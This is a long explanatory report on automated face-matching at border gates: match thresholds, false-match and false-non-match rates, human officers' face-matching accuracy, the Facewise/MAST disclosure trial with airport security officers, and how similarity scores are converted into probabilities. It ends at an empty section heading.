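# What a face-matching system should tell the border officer who reviews its decision

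## How a face check at a border works and what the officer is asked to do

Automated face verification uses software to check that the person holding a travel document is the person pictured in it. Border agencies use it at passport gates, and airlines and security agencies use it at airport checkpoints. An officer nearby can usually accept or overrule the result, based on a screen that may show little more than two photographs and a verdict. The screen could also show how certain the result is, how likely the opposite answer is, which parts of the face most affected the score, whether the picture was too poor to judge, and whose faces the developers used for training and testing. All of this takes time to read, and some of it can mislead. Deciding what would help the officer requires knowing what the software does and what the officer is there to add.

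### One traveller at a gate

Britain is a good example because an independent inspectorate monitors its border and publishes the findings. Border Force, which staffs British passport control, has used automated gates since 2008 and ran 293 of them at 21 UK ports in 2023 (Neal, *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, 2024).

The traveller lays a passport on the reader. The gate reads the printed details page and then opens the chip, which stores a digital copy of the photo. According to *An inspection of ePassport gates*, by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), the gate then runs security checks on the document, searches government watchlists, tests whether someone is trying to trick the camera, and compares the live face with the stored photo. The gate opens only if both the traveller and the document pass. *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated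 Border Control (ABC) Systems*, by the EU's border agency, Frontex, describes the document checks in detail, including checks on the issuing country's digital signature and on whether the printed details match the chip.

Those document checks can establish that a passport is genuine, but not that it belongs to the traveller carrying it. An impostor, meaning a traveller who presents another person's document, may carry a genuine passport, and catching them then depends almost entirely on the face comparison.

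Before comparing two faces, the software turns each one into a template, a long list of numbers, because comparing the photographs directly would work badly. Lighting, head angle, expression, glasses and ten years of ageing all change the picture of a face, while two strangers (or two sisters) may look very alike, as Kim, Jain and Liu explain in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). A neural network, trained on large collections of labelled photos, produces the template. In one well-known training method, the network processes three photos at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts the network until the two templates of the same person are closer to each other than either is to the stranger's, by a fixed margin. After enough rounds, two photos of one person tend to produce similar templates even when the pictures look different.

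Nobody decides what any single number in the list stands for. Kim and colleagues point out that the network blends scars, expression, age and everything else visible into one template, which makes it hard to tell which feature produced a match. The pipeline therefore does not naturally provide reasons for an officer who wants them.

The system then compares the two templates and produces a similarity score. One common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows a and b in a space with hundreds of dimensions:

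s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated. Vendors rescale this number differently, so 0.6 from one product and 4,000 from another might mean the same thing. The score measures how alike two faces are on the vendor's own scale, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that they belong to one person.

Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system declares a match, and the gate opens if everything else is in order. If the score is below it, the gate stays shut and the traveller goes to an officer.

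### The threshold and its two errors

A pair of images can show one person (a same-person pair) or two people (a different-person pair). The technical literature calls these mated and non-mated pairs. A false match occurs when the system declares a different-person pair to be one person, and a false non-match occurs when it declares a same-person pair to be two people. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it. Both rates depend on the threshold, so neither can be interpreted without knowing it.

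A toy example shows why. Suppose a laboratory runs twenty pairs through an algorithm that scores from 0 to 100:

- Same-person pairs: 91, 88, 84, 80, 77, 73, 69, 64, 58, 47
- Different-person pairs: 62, 55, 49, 41, 36, 30, 27, 22, 15, 9

| Threshold | False matches (of 10) | False non-matches (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 |
| 65 | 0 | 3 |

The algorithm and the faces stay the same from row to row. Raising the threshold rejects the last lookalike, who scored 62, but also turns away three honest travellers. The scores of lookalikes and honest travellers overlap between 47 and 62, so no threshold classifies everyone correctly. A better algorithm shrinks the overlap. The border agency has to set the threshold within it by deciding whether accepting a lookalike or turning away an honest traveller is the worse mistake.

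In practice, an evaluator first chooses a tolerable false match rate and then finds the threshold that produces it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face algorithms, does this separately for each algorithm, as its *FRTE Demographics* describes. Thresholds in the field are less exact. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system's owner starts with the vendor's recommendation and refines it with tests or operating logs, and that the resulting false match rate still varies with image quality and with who is travelling.

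The two errors also have different causes. NIST explains that false non-matches depend heavily on picture quality, which suffers when a dark face is in poor light or nobody has tilted the camera for a very tall traveller. False matches come mainly from real likeness between two faces, and they occur even in pristine images. So when the gate rejects someone, the officer can often see a likely reason in the live photo, but when it wrongly accepts someone, the officer may see only two people who look alike. Both error rates also differ between groups of travellers.

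### Searching a list of passengers

The checks described so far use one-to-one comparison, or verification, in which the software tests whether the traveler is the person the passport identifies. Some US exit checks work differently. In a pilot that began in late 2018, passengers boarding a plane look into a camera, and the system searches a gallery of photos of the people expected on that flight. A match replaces the boarding pass and, for visa holders, records their departure.

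Grother and colleagues simulated 567 such flights, each with 420 passengers, using real entry and exit photos. They set the threshold so that a person who did not belong on the flight would match somebody in the gallery once in 3,333 searches. With one earlier photo of each passenger, seven recent algorithms recognised at least 99.5% of travellers at the first attempt. With galleries of 42,000, the size a central security checkpoint might need, error rates were often three times as high.

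In a search, a person who isn't in the gallery has many chances to resemble someone who is. If the software treats the search as 420 separate comparisons, one false hit in 3,333 searches requires a false match rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per comparison. This conversion is rough because, as NIST cautions, some search algorithms don't work that way. Grother and colleagues translate their setting into one mismatch in about eight flights, which holds only if nobody boarding is in the gallery. On an ordinary flight almost everyone is, so such mismatches should be far rarer.

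Matching against a gallery can also mistake the traveller for another passenger, which verification cannot do. One of the NIST researchers saw this happen while watching boarding at five airports in June 2019. The cameras also captured airline staff who walked into view, and the system matched them to people on the flight. Gate staff do not normally see the list of candidates behind a result. The rest of this report considers the officer who checks a person against a document.

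### How accurate the software is now

NIST continually updates its one-to-one evaluation. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarizes the results as of 19 October 2026, with one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology is a vendor, and its own algorithm is in the ranking. The last two columns give the false non-match rate for the best algorithm and the median algorithm, respectively.

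| Images compared | False match rate held at | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Police photos taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

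Poor photography is a much bigger problem for a good algorithm than ageing, which is a small one. The kiosk pictures come from unattended cameras, and many show the face tilted downwards or cut part of it off. Even the best algorithm misses one genuine pair in thirty on these pictures, at a more lenient false match rate than the border tests use. The choice of product matters too. Biometric Update reported in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* that an algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photos in the March 2026 edition of the same evaluation had a false non-match rate of 1.08%. That is about four times the best figure in the October results.

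A passport gate compares the posed portrait on the chip, which is like a visa photo, with a picture from an automatic camera, which is more like a kiosk photo. None of these tests pairs the two, so a real gate probably falls somewhere between the top and bottom rows, depending on the camera and the light.

NIST gets the "one in a million" figure by pairing strangers, and the only restriction in these tests is that both be of the same sex. A sensible impostor borrows the passport of someone who looks similar, so an impostor's real chance of passing is higher than one in a million, though these tests don't measure how much higher. Grother and colleagues also note that a false match rate usually describes people picked more or less at random, and that catching someone who uses cosmetics or a mask takes additional software.

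### How accurate people are

People are very good at recognising faces they know and tend to assume, wrongly, that this skill carries over to strangers. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which an algorithm that is weak by present standards beat thousands of customs inspectors on straightforward comparisons.

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment closest to the border officer's job. Thirty officers took part at their own desks in the Sydney Passport Office, and 34 students played the applicants. Each student handed an officer a card with a code number. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop displayed a photo of either that student or a similar-looking one. The officer had ten seconds to compare the photo with the person and answer "valid" or "invalid". The students could not see the screen and did not know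 whether their card was valid or fraudulent, so their behaviour could not give the answer away. About half the cards were fraudulent, and officers judged an average of about 13 of each kind.

They accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

The test was easier than real life in at least two ways. The photos were only days old, whereas a passport photo can be many years old. The experimenters also had to find each lookalike among about 17 students of the same sex, from a mixed group, so many of the "fraudulent" photos were not especially close matches. A real impostor can look for a passport with a closer match. On the other hand, the officers knew that they were being tested and that fraud was common, which probably made them more alert than they would be on an ordinary afternoon.

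The officers in the research had on average more than eight years in the job, and some had over twenty, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of three tests. Nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. On a standard test of 40 photo pairs, they scored 79.2%, which was not significantly different from the general population's 81.3%. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they almost never find out whether they were right.

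Officers vary widely around these averages. Some made no errors, and a significant number scored below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (Lander, Bruce and Bindemann, 2018) reports that scores on the same standard test range from 53% to 100% in the wider population. Some officers could usefully second-guess a good algorithm, while others do little better than chance, and a screen designed for the average officer may suit neither group.

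The 14% and NIST's one in a million are not directly comparable, because White and colleagues picked lookalikes and NIST did not. But the gap is so large that the humans would still compare badly after allowing for this.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Error percentages depend both on how well a person can tell matching faces from non-matching ones and on which answer the person favours when in doubt. Someone who accepts every traveller never rejects a valid passport, but this doesn't show any skill at matching faces. Experiments on officers and software often report the two separately, using measures from signal detection theory.

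In this theory, each pair of faces gives the officer an impression of likeness, which works like a private similarity score. Impressions of same-person pairs follow a bell curve around a high value, and those of different-person pairs follow a bell curve of the same width around a lower value. The officer answers "same" whenever the impression passes their own threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, or the criterion c, is the distance of the officer's threshold from the midpoint between those centres.

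Let H be the share of same-person pairs that the officer calls "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that the officer also calls "same". Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 is guessing. A negative c means a lean towards "same", and a positive c a lean towards "different". Some researchers count "different" as the answer to be detected, which flips the sign of c and leaves d′ alone.

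For the passport officers facing live applicants, H was 0.94 and F was 0.14. That gives d′ = 1.55 + 1.08, or about 2.6, and c of about −0.24: good but far from perfect discrimination, with a mild lean towards accepting. (These are rough values from group averages. Researchers normally work out d′ for each person.)

White and colleagues later tested people on pairs of photos and found the opposite bias. Each pair contained a new photo and either a two-year-old photo or one of unknown age from a current official ID. Officers and students together got 70.9% of same-person pairs right and 89.4% of different-person pairs. By the same formulas, d′ falls to about 1.8 and c becomes +0.35. Older photos made the task harder and made people more likely to answer "different", presumably because faces change over the years. An officer's bias therefore depends partly on the photos, and the software's answer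 can change it too.

A drop in accepted frauds is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a new screen works, because officers can also accept fewer frauds by becoming warier. Suppose the officers in the live test became warier, raising c to +0.5, while their ability to tell faces apart stayed the same (d′ = 2.6). They would accept 3.5% of fraudulent photos instead of 14%, but they would also reject 21% of valid ones instead of 6%.

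### What the officer is up against

Border Force divides the work at its gates among three officers. A roving officer watches the queue for travellers who may need protection or further questions. A monitoring officer supervises the gates from a screen and has some power to intervene. A referrals officer deals face to face with everyone the gates did not let through and is supposed to catch impostors by questioning travellers, watching their behaviour and using technical aids.

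Neal's inspectors observed this work at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted in May 2023. Roving officers spent their time managing queues. Guidance limits a stint at the monitoring screen to an hour, but inspectors saw officers do three hours. At Luton, the referrals desks stood in a noisy crowd of air crew, airport staff and passengers needing assistance. Many passengers were sent there because of old immigration records rather than any problem with their faces, and some had since received permission to stay. UK government guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* (2026), still lists a missing digital permission among the common reasons a gate stays closed. Most passport desks had a face-comparison camera for detecting impostors, and the operating procedure told referrals officers to consider using it, but inspectors did not see anyone use one at any of the three airports. Neal thought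 the number of record-related cases might explain that, which seems plausible because officers who spend the day clearing up database errors have little reason to suspect faces.

Impostors are also rare. Nobody knows how rare, though Grother and colleagues expect them to account for a very small percentage of attempts. This example assumes 10 impostors in 100,000 travellers, purely for the arithmetic. With the median algorithm in NIST's visa-to-border test, about 780 genuine travellers fail the face comparison. If all 10 impostors fail it too, the officer sees 790 people. At the error rates from Sydney, the officer would wrongly stop about 47 genuine travellers, correctly stop eight or nine impostors, and let one or two through. More than five in six of the people stopped would be genuine travellers. Reviewing people who fail the comparison is the easier half of the job, because the software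 has already flagged them and the officer has time to ask questions and look at the document, which the face comparison can't do.

Suppose one of the ten impostors found a passport with a very close likeness, and the gate opened. The software has then accepted about 99,000 faces, all correctly except this one. An officer who re-examined all of them with the accuracy of the Sydney group would have an 86% chance of catching the impostor, but would also stop nearly 6,000 genuine travellers. No airport could run like that, so in practice the officer trusts the match and keeps the queue moving, unless the screen flags the few accepted faces that deserve another look.

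## Facewise: a full set of disclosures tested on airport security officers

Researchers at Arizona State University, working with the US Department of Homeland Security, built Facewise, a screen that shows the officer almost everything a face-matching system could disclose. In a study of 152 airport security officers, they compared it with a plain screen that shows little more than the verdict. Officers with the full screen rated the system more highly, and trusted it more on one of two questionnaires, but were not significantly more accurate (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*).

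The researchers used a checklist, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), to choose what to put on the full screen. MAST began as a set of rules for human intelligence analysts.

### A scorecard borrowed from intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies have formal standards for how analysts write up their findings. The Belfer Center at Harvard (2024) traces them to a law that drew on the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. The law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished reports are timely, objective and properly reasoned. ODNI set out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Nine of them cover "tradecraft", or professional technique. Among other things, analysts must describe how good their sources are,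 explain how uncertain their conclusions are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

In 2019 a joint government and private-sector programme turned the nine standards into a scorecard for AI. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, argue for holding a machine's output to standards much like those for an analyst's report. An evaluator scores the system on each criterion from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The authors were thinking mainly of software that sorts and summarises documents, and they did not expect every system to score 3 on everything. One of their examples, a program that links chat messages to objects tracked on video, gets 0 for alternatives. They still consider it adequate because its users work in real time and can't weigh options for long, and an officer with a queue is in much the same position.

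These criteria are hard to apply to face matching. The software makes one yes-or-no judgement from two pictures, so the designers had to decide what "sourcing" or "logic" would mean on the screen. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's general method. Designers set a target score for each criterion, think of features that would reach it, combine the features into a mock-up, and ask outsiders to score it. They then repeat the process with a working prototype. The paper's worked example is READIT, a document-summarising tool that the team built alongside Facewise.

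### What the officer sees

The first Facewise page shows an ID photo on the left and a "live" photo, with an airport behind the face, on the right. The officer decides whether they show the same person before seeing the system's answer. The team chose this order because its earlier paper, *Decision Deferral in a Human-AI Joint Face-Matching Task* (Salehi, Chiou and colleagues, 2021), suggested that it improves accuracy.

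The second page enlarges the two faces, puts the officer's answer next to the system's, and lets the officer change it. On the plain version there is nothing more except the ID's expiry date. The full version adds the system's confidence as a percentage, a tick or cross for whether the ID is valid, and a button marked "View Details". The details include:

- the probability that the faces match and the probability that they don't
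- highlights on the parts of the face that most affected the answer
- the image collections used for training, with the race and gender of the people in them
- the algorithm's performance on its training data
- a running report on how the officer's decisions compare with the system's

When the officer presses "Final Decision", an alert may appear if the system is too uncertain, depending on what the officer decided. Other alerts flag travellers who need extra screening under the rules.

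An appendix to *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same trial, matches these features to the nine criteria. The last two columns below give the officers' average ratings of each version. The scale still runs from poor to excellent, but the trial numbered it 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3.

| Criterion | What it covers | Feature of the full version | Full | Plain |
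|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Where data and methods come from | Training collections, with race and gender of the people shown | 2.85 | 2.48 |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the result is, and why | Confidence percentage, an explanation of it, low-certainty alert | 2.85 | 2.32 |
| Distinguishing | Keeping results apart from underlying data | Warning that the ID is expired, invalid or digitally altered | 3.19 | 2.15 |
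| Alternatives | Other plausible results | Similarity and dissimilarity probabilities | 2.79 | 2.33 |
| Relevance | Usefulness for the task | Details page and alerts | 3.00 | 2.34 |
| Logic | How the system reached its result | Explanation that the larger probability decides | 2.97 | 2.07 |
| Change | Consistency with earlier results | Report on agreement between officer and system | 2.88 | 2.51 |
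| Accuracy | Making the best judgement the information allows | Confidence percentage again, and performance on training data | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Visualization | Clear and relevant pictures | Enlarged photos with influential features highlighted | 3.14 | 2.42 |

The items on the list are less varied than they look. Facewise calculates its confidence figure from how far a pair lies from the threshold, and the same calculation produces the two probabilities, the larger of which is the confidence. Assuming the two add up to 100%, an officer who has read "90% same" learns nothing new from "10% different". Uncertainty, alternatives, accuracy and most of logic therefore depend on a single number, and if that number is unreliable, so are all four.

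In the directive, "distinguishing" means separating evidence from the analyst's assumptions, but in Facewise it means separating good documents from bad ones. Checking documents is useful, but it has no bearing on whether two faces match. This criterion produced the largest difference in ratings, just over one point.

### The trial

The officers worked for the Transportation Security Administration at three major airports in Arizona, Nevada and California. They volunteered, and federal rules allowed the researchers to offer them only light refreshments. About half had three years of experience or less, and about a quarter had ten years or more. The researchers randomly assigned them to the two versions and dropped six people for very slow responses or very low accuracy, which left 73 in each group.

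Each officer watched a video about the interface and took a quiz. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers told everyone that the previous person in the post had failed and been put on probation, then demoted. The officers then judged 80 pairs of faces in random order, which took roughly half an hour, about as long as a real stint at the document-checking position. Afterward, they filled out questionnaires.

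Half the pairs were easy and half were hard. A pilot study had confirmed that ordinary people tended to get the hard ones wrong. Most of the hard pairs came from a database of siblings, which was a good choice because an impostor with a brother's passport is one of the cases where a border agency most needs the officer to notice a mismatch. The algorithm was right on more than 95% of the easy pairs, but on only about 60% of the hard ones according to the preprint, or about 56% according to the published paper. The officers knew that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them how often, or that some pairs were harder than others.

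| Measure | Full version | Plain version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | < 0.001 |
| Trust, 12-item questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 |
| Trust, 15-item questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 0.188 |
| Perceived risk of using it (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 3.10 | 0.021 |
| Perceived benefit (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.01 | 0.031 |
| Credibility of results (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.23 | 0.712 |
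| Average response time | 13.3 s | 11.3 s | 0.010 |
| Correct answers | 77% | 75% | 0.097 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions really had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The two groups gave about the same ratings for usability and engagement, so the full version's extra features don't seem to have made it noticeably harder or duller to use.

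### Why accuracy barely moved

Two percentage points is less than two pairs out of 80. The averages and spreads that Salehi and colleagues report give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about four and a half. So a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The slowdown is clearer. At these speeds, an officer who only compared faces would check about 270 people an hour instead of 320.

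More worryingly, there is no sign that the officers improved on the algorithm, even though that is why an officer is there. With its help, they scored 75% and 77%. Its accuracy on the easy and hard pairs implies that it would have scored between 75% and 80% on the whole set by itself. The trial had no group of officers working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the algorithm helped them.

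The overall score could also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose the algorithm is right on 62 pairs and wrong on 18. An officer who always agrees with it gets 62 right. An officer who corrects nine of its mistakes but overrules nine of its correct answers also gets 62 right. The published results give only the total share correct, so they don't show whether the full screen helped anyone catch the algorithm's errors. They also don't separate false matches from false non-matches, so readers can't work out sensitivity or response bias.

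Salehi and colleagues suggest that the images may have varied too little and that the algorithm used in both versions was not good enough. They also point to earlier research in which transparency alone did not improve performance. The explanation about the algorithm seems incomplete, because a weak algorithm leaves more mistakes for the officer to catch and should therefore give a good disclosure more chances to help.

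The result makes more sense if the disclosures were poor too. An algorithm that mistakes two sisters for one woman may do so with high confidence, and the confidence percentage then pushes the officer towards the wrong answer. The researchers do not report whether confidence was lower on the pairs the algorithm got wrong. The performance figure on the details page may have misled officers in the same way. The algorithm had reached 95% on test data during development, and if the page showed that figure, it greatly overstated performance on this set of faces.

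The officers may also have hardly looked at the details. The full version took only two seconds longer per pair on average, which isn't enough time to read a page of probabilities and training data. The team logged button clicks but has not published how often officers opened the page. If few did, the experiment mostly tested what the full version showed automatically: a confidence percentage, a tick or cross for the ID, and the occasional alert.

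Because the researchers changed all the features at once, the design could not show whether, for example, a helpful alert and a misleading percentage had cancelled each other out. Cohen and colleagues mention a later analysis of the face-matching case, which found that how people interacted with the system helps explain when such features improve decisions. So the small average effect may combine results from officers who benefited and officers who didn't.

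The team's other experiment had a similar result. Twenty-three intelligence analysts used READIT to look for a terrorist plot in fictional news reports. The full version again scored much higher on MAST (27.8 against 19.9), and its users took about ten minutes longer. Their written reports scored 2.82 out of 5 on average, against 3.33 for reports by users of the plain version. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the full version helped.

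### From the checkpoint to the border

The participants were security officers who check passengers' IDs at airport checkpoints for a living, which is close to what a border officer does. In the test, however, they judged photographs on a screen, with no traveller to question and no passport to handle.

The algorithm's accuracy is a bigger obstacle to generalising. According to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), a Homeland Security report found that the systems in use at some US airports were more than 99% accurate overall, and 98% accurate for self-identified Black volunteers, the group with the lowest success rate. The comparison is loose because the Facewise researchers deliberately picked hard pairs. But their officers saw the system get roughly 16 to 20 pairs wrong in one short session, while an officer at a real checkpoint may see very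 few errors in a whole shift. Officers who rarely see the system fail have much less reason to check its confidence, so they may pay even less attention to these disclosures than the officers in the study did.

### What the trust ratings measure

Both groups used the same algorithm on the same faces, so it made the same mistakes for everyone. The officers with the full screen still trusted it more on the 12-item questionnaire, thought it less risky to use, and gave it a higher MAST rating for accuracy, 2.82 against 2.42.

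This is strong evidence against using trust ratings to judge how trustworthy a system is. On the hard pairs this algorithm was not much better than a coin toss, so it did not warrant extra trust from the officers. In *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) define trust as the user's belief that the system will be helpful and safe in a given situation, and trustworthiness as the matching property of the system. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* argues more generally that designers of high-stakes systems should aim for trust that fits the system's reliability, instead of as much trust as possible.

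Unlike the plain version, the full version warned officers when it was unsure. The accuracy results offer little evidence that these warnings led to better decisions, so they are a weak reason to think the full version deserved more trust.

The two trust questionnaires also gave different results. The 15-item one has a section on process, meaning how the system does its job, where explanations ought to make the most difference. The averages for that section were 4.68 and 4.52 (p = 0.47), so officers who had the explanations available did not feel that they understood the system noticeably better. Salehi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because one questionnaire mixes positive and negative statements and the other has only positive ones.

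Their main argument for MAST is that officers who gave Facewise a higher MAST score also tended to trust it more. Each extra MAST point went with 0.10 more on the first trust scale and 0.12 more on the second, and MAST scores accounted for 31% and 37% of the variation in trust on the two scales. But each officer filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, and an officer who simply liked Facewise would have rated it well on every one.

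The full screen raised the average MAST score by 5.5 points. If a higher MAST score produced more trust at the rates above, then by a rough calculation trust on the second scale should have risen by about 0.66. It rose by 0.26, which could be chance. On the credibility questions, which asked how accurate and believable the results seemed, the predicted rise was about 0.6 and the actual rise was 0.08. The first trust scale does fit, with a predicted rise of 0.55 and an actual rise of 0.44. Much of the correlation probably comes from how each officer felt about the system in general. The nine MAST ratings also moved closely together, as they would if officers were giving their overall impression each time.

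Even the gap in MAST scores is less impressive than it looks, because the questionnaire made the plain version's omissions obvious. It paired each criterion with a description of the relevant feature in the officer's own version. According to the appendix's description of sourcing in the plain version, the interface doesn't name its image sources or give the demographics of the people in the images. Officers who had apparently just read this still gave the plain version a generous 2.48 out of 4 for sourcing.

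Salehi and colleagues anticipate the objection that they used MAST both to design the screens and to judge them. They answer that the officers had no part in designing or developing MAST and so had no reason to favour it. This addresses the officers' self-interest but doesn't make the result more informative, because a higher score mainly confirms that officers could tell which screen had more on it.

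The researchers became more cautious between the two versions of their paper. In the 2023 abstract, they warned that higher MAST ratings might not lead to better joint performance. In the 2024 abstract, they added that the connection between MAST and appropriate trust or trustworthiness "remains an open question". They also acknowledge not checking whether officers' trust matched the system's performance. One way to check is to look at what people do instead of asking them how they feel. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) derives a measure of calibrated trust from users' decisions and their outcomes.

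### The scorecard as documentation

MAST has a better case as a tool for the people who build and buy these systems. Salehi and colleagues see it as a way to record information about a system that might otherwise go undocumented, in terms practitioners already accept. Blasch and colleagues intend it to accompany datasheets, which describe a data set, and model cards, which describe a model and its intended uses. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021) suggests that reasonably good ratings could indicate whether a system is fit for certification, though it treats the checklist as provisional.

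A border agency could turn the nine criteria into nine questions for a vendor. Which images did the developers train the system on? What does the confidence figure mean, and how did they calculate it? Does the system recognise an altered photo? If the vendor can't answer, the agency finds out before installing the system. The agency can also spend weeks considering the answers, which an officer with only seconds can't do.

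This also weakens the case for showing the officer everything the vendor should document. Blasch and colleagues warn that transparency can complicate the interface, put more information on display and slow the system down, and the extra two seconds per pair in Facewise are a small example. An agency could require all nine answers on file and still show the officer only one or two.

The MAST scorecard is not sufficient for certifying a system. Facewise gets credit for displaying a confidence percentage whether or not that percentage helps predict its errors. Because the nine ratings are added together, good pictures can also make up for poor accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' design method partly addresses these problems by encouraging teams to measure how often users follow a prototype's recommendations and how good the resulting decisions are, and to consider those figures alongside the MAST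 scores before deciding whether the prototype is finished.

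## Turning a similarity score into a probability of same or different

An officer who reads "90%" on a screen like Facewise's will expect the system to be right nine times out of ten. A similarity score alone can't justify that expectation. Calculating the probability also requires knowing how often same-person and different-person pairs get that score, and what proportion of travellers are impostors.

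### Why 0.8 is not 80%

*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) points out that training controls the relative distances between templates but not the absolute ones, so a given cosine similarity does not correspond to a fixed probability of a match.

The same similarity score can therefore mean very different things for different networks. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) mentions a network whose threshold is a cosine distance of about 0.2. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so this network switches from "different" to "same" at a similarity of about 0.8, and a pair that scores 0.8 is about as doubtful as a pair can be. But 0.8 is a very high score for EdgeFace, the small network tested in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*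 (Apila, 2026). The strictest threshold in that study was 0.725, which let through one different-person pair in 100,000 in the calibration data.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

To find out what a score means, a developer runs the software on thousands of pairs with known answers and draws two curves. One, g(s), shows how common each score s is among same-person pairs. The other, f(s), shows how common it is among different-person pairs. Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, draw g by placing a small bell curve K of width h on each of the N same-person scores and averaging the results:

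g(s) = (1 / Nh) Σ K((s − sᵢ) / h)

They draw f from the different-person scores in the same way. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second:

LR = g(s) / f(s)

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 40 means the score is 40 times more likely if the photos show the same person than if they show different people. An LR of 1/10 means the score is 10 times more likely if they show different people.

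This is still not the chance that the traveller is genuine. The likelihood ratio only tells the agency how far to shift the chance that applied before the comparison. If π is the share of genuine travellers in the queue, Bayes' rule gives

P(same | s) = π g(s) / [π g(s) + (1 − π) f(s)]

or, more simply, the odds after the comparison equal the odds before it times the LR.

Suppose 20% of impostors but only 2% of genuine travellers get a certain low score. That score is ten times as likely when the two faces belong to different people as when they belong to the same person. If 40% of genuine travellers and 1% of impostors get a certain high score, that score is 40 times as likely when the faces belong to the same person.

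| | Half are impostors | One in 1,000 is an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine travellers with the low score | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Impostors with the low score | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance that a low score means two people | 91% | 1% |
| Genuine travellers with the high score | 20,000 | 39,960 |
| Impostors with the high score | 500 | 1 |
| Chance that a high score means one person | 97.6% | 99.9975% |

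The software and the scores are the same in both columns. If a laboratory tests with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs and puts the resulting percentage on the officer's screen, the officer reads "91% different" about a person who is almost certainly genuine. The low score still has some value at the border, because it raises the chance of an impostor tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

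Neto and colleagues use equal shares by default, which turns the formula into g / (g + f), and suggest that a border agency use its own figure for π. No agency knows that figure, and it probably differs between routes. The agency also cannot use the share of impostors among travellers whose faces the gate has already rejected. The gate rejected them because of the score, so applying the LR to that share would count the same evidence twice.

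The choice of different-person pairs matters just as much. If a developer draws f from random strangers, the curve won't cover impostors who borrowed a lookalike's passport. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, generated almost 5,000 synthetic people and ran eight face recognition systems on them. Between 74% and 84% of lookalike pairs got an LR above 1, which wrongly favours "same person", and 7% to 9% got an LR above 100. Synthetic lookalikes may not resemble each other the way real ones do, but if the figures are roughly right, the officer's screen would show strong evidence of a match for about one lookalike in twelve.

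A similarity score also leaves out how ordinary a face is. Two people with common features can look alike by chance, so the same score is weaker evidence that two images show one person when the faces are ordinary than when they are unusual. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, simulated populations in which the true likelihood ratio was known and found that methods using similarity alone were inadequate.

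A gate camera takes several pictures, which a system can combine. Neto and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of the separate comparisons, which is correct if the comparisons are independent. In most of their tests, adding reference photos made the probabilities more accurate. But nearly identical video frames are not independent. If five such frames each have a likelihood ratio of 10, multiplying them gives 100,000, even though the fifth frame adds almost no information to the first.

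### How to check a stated probability

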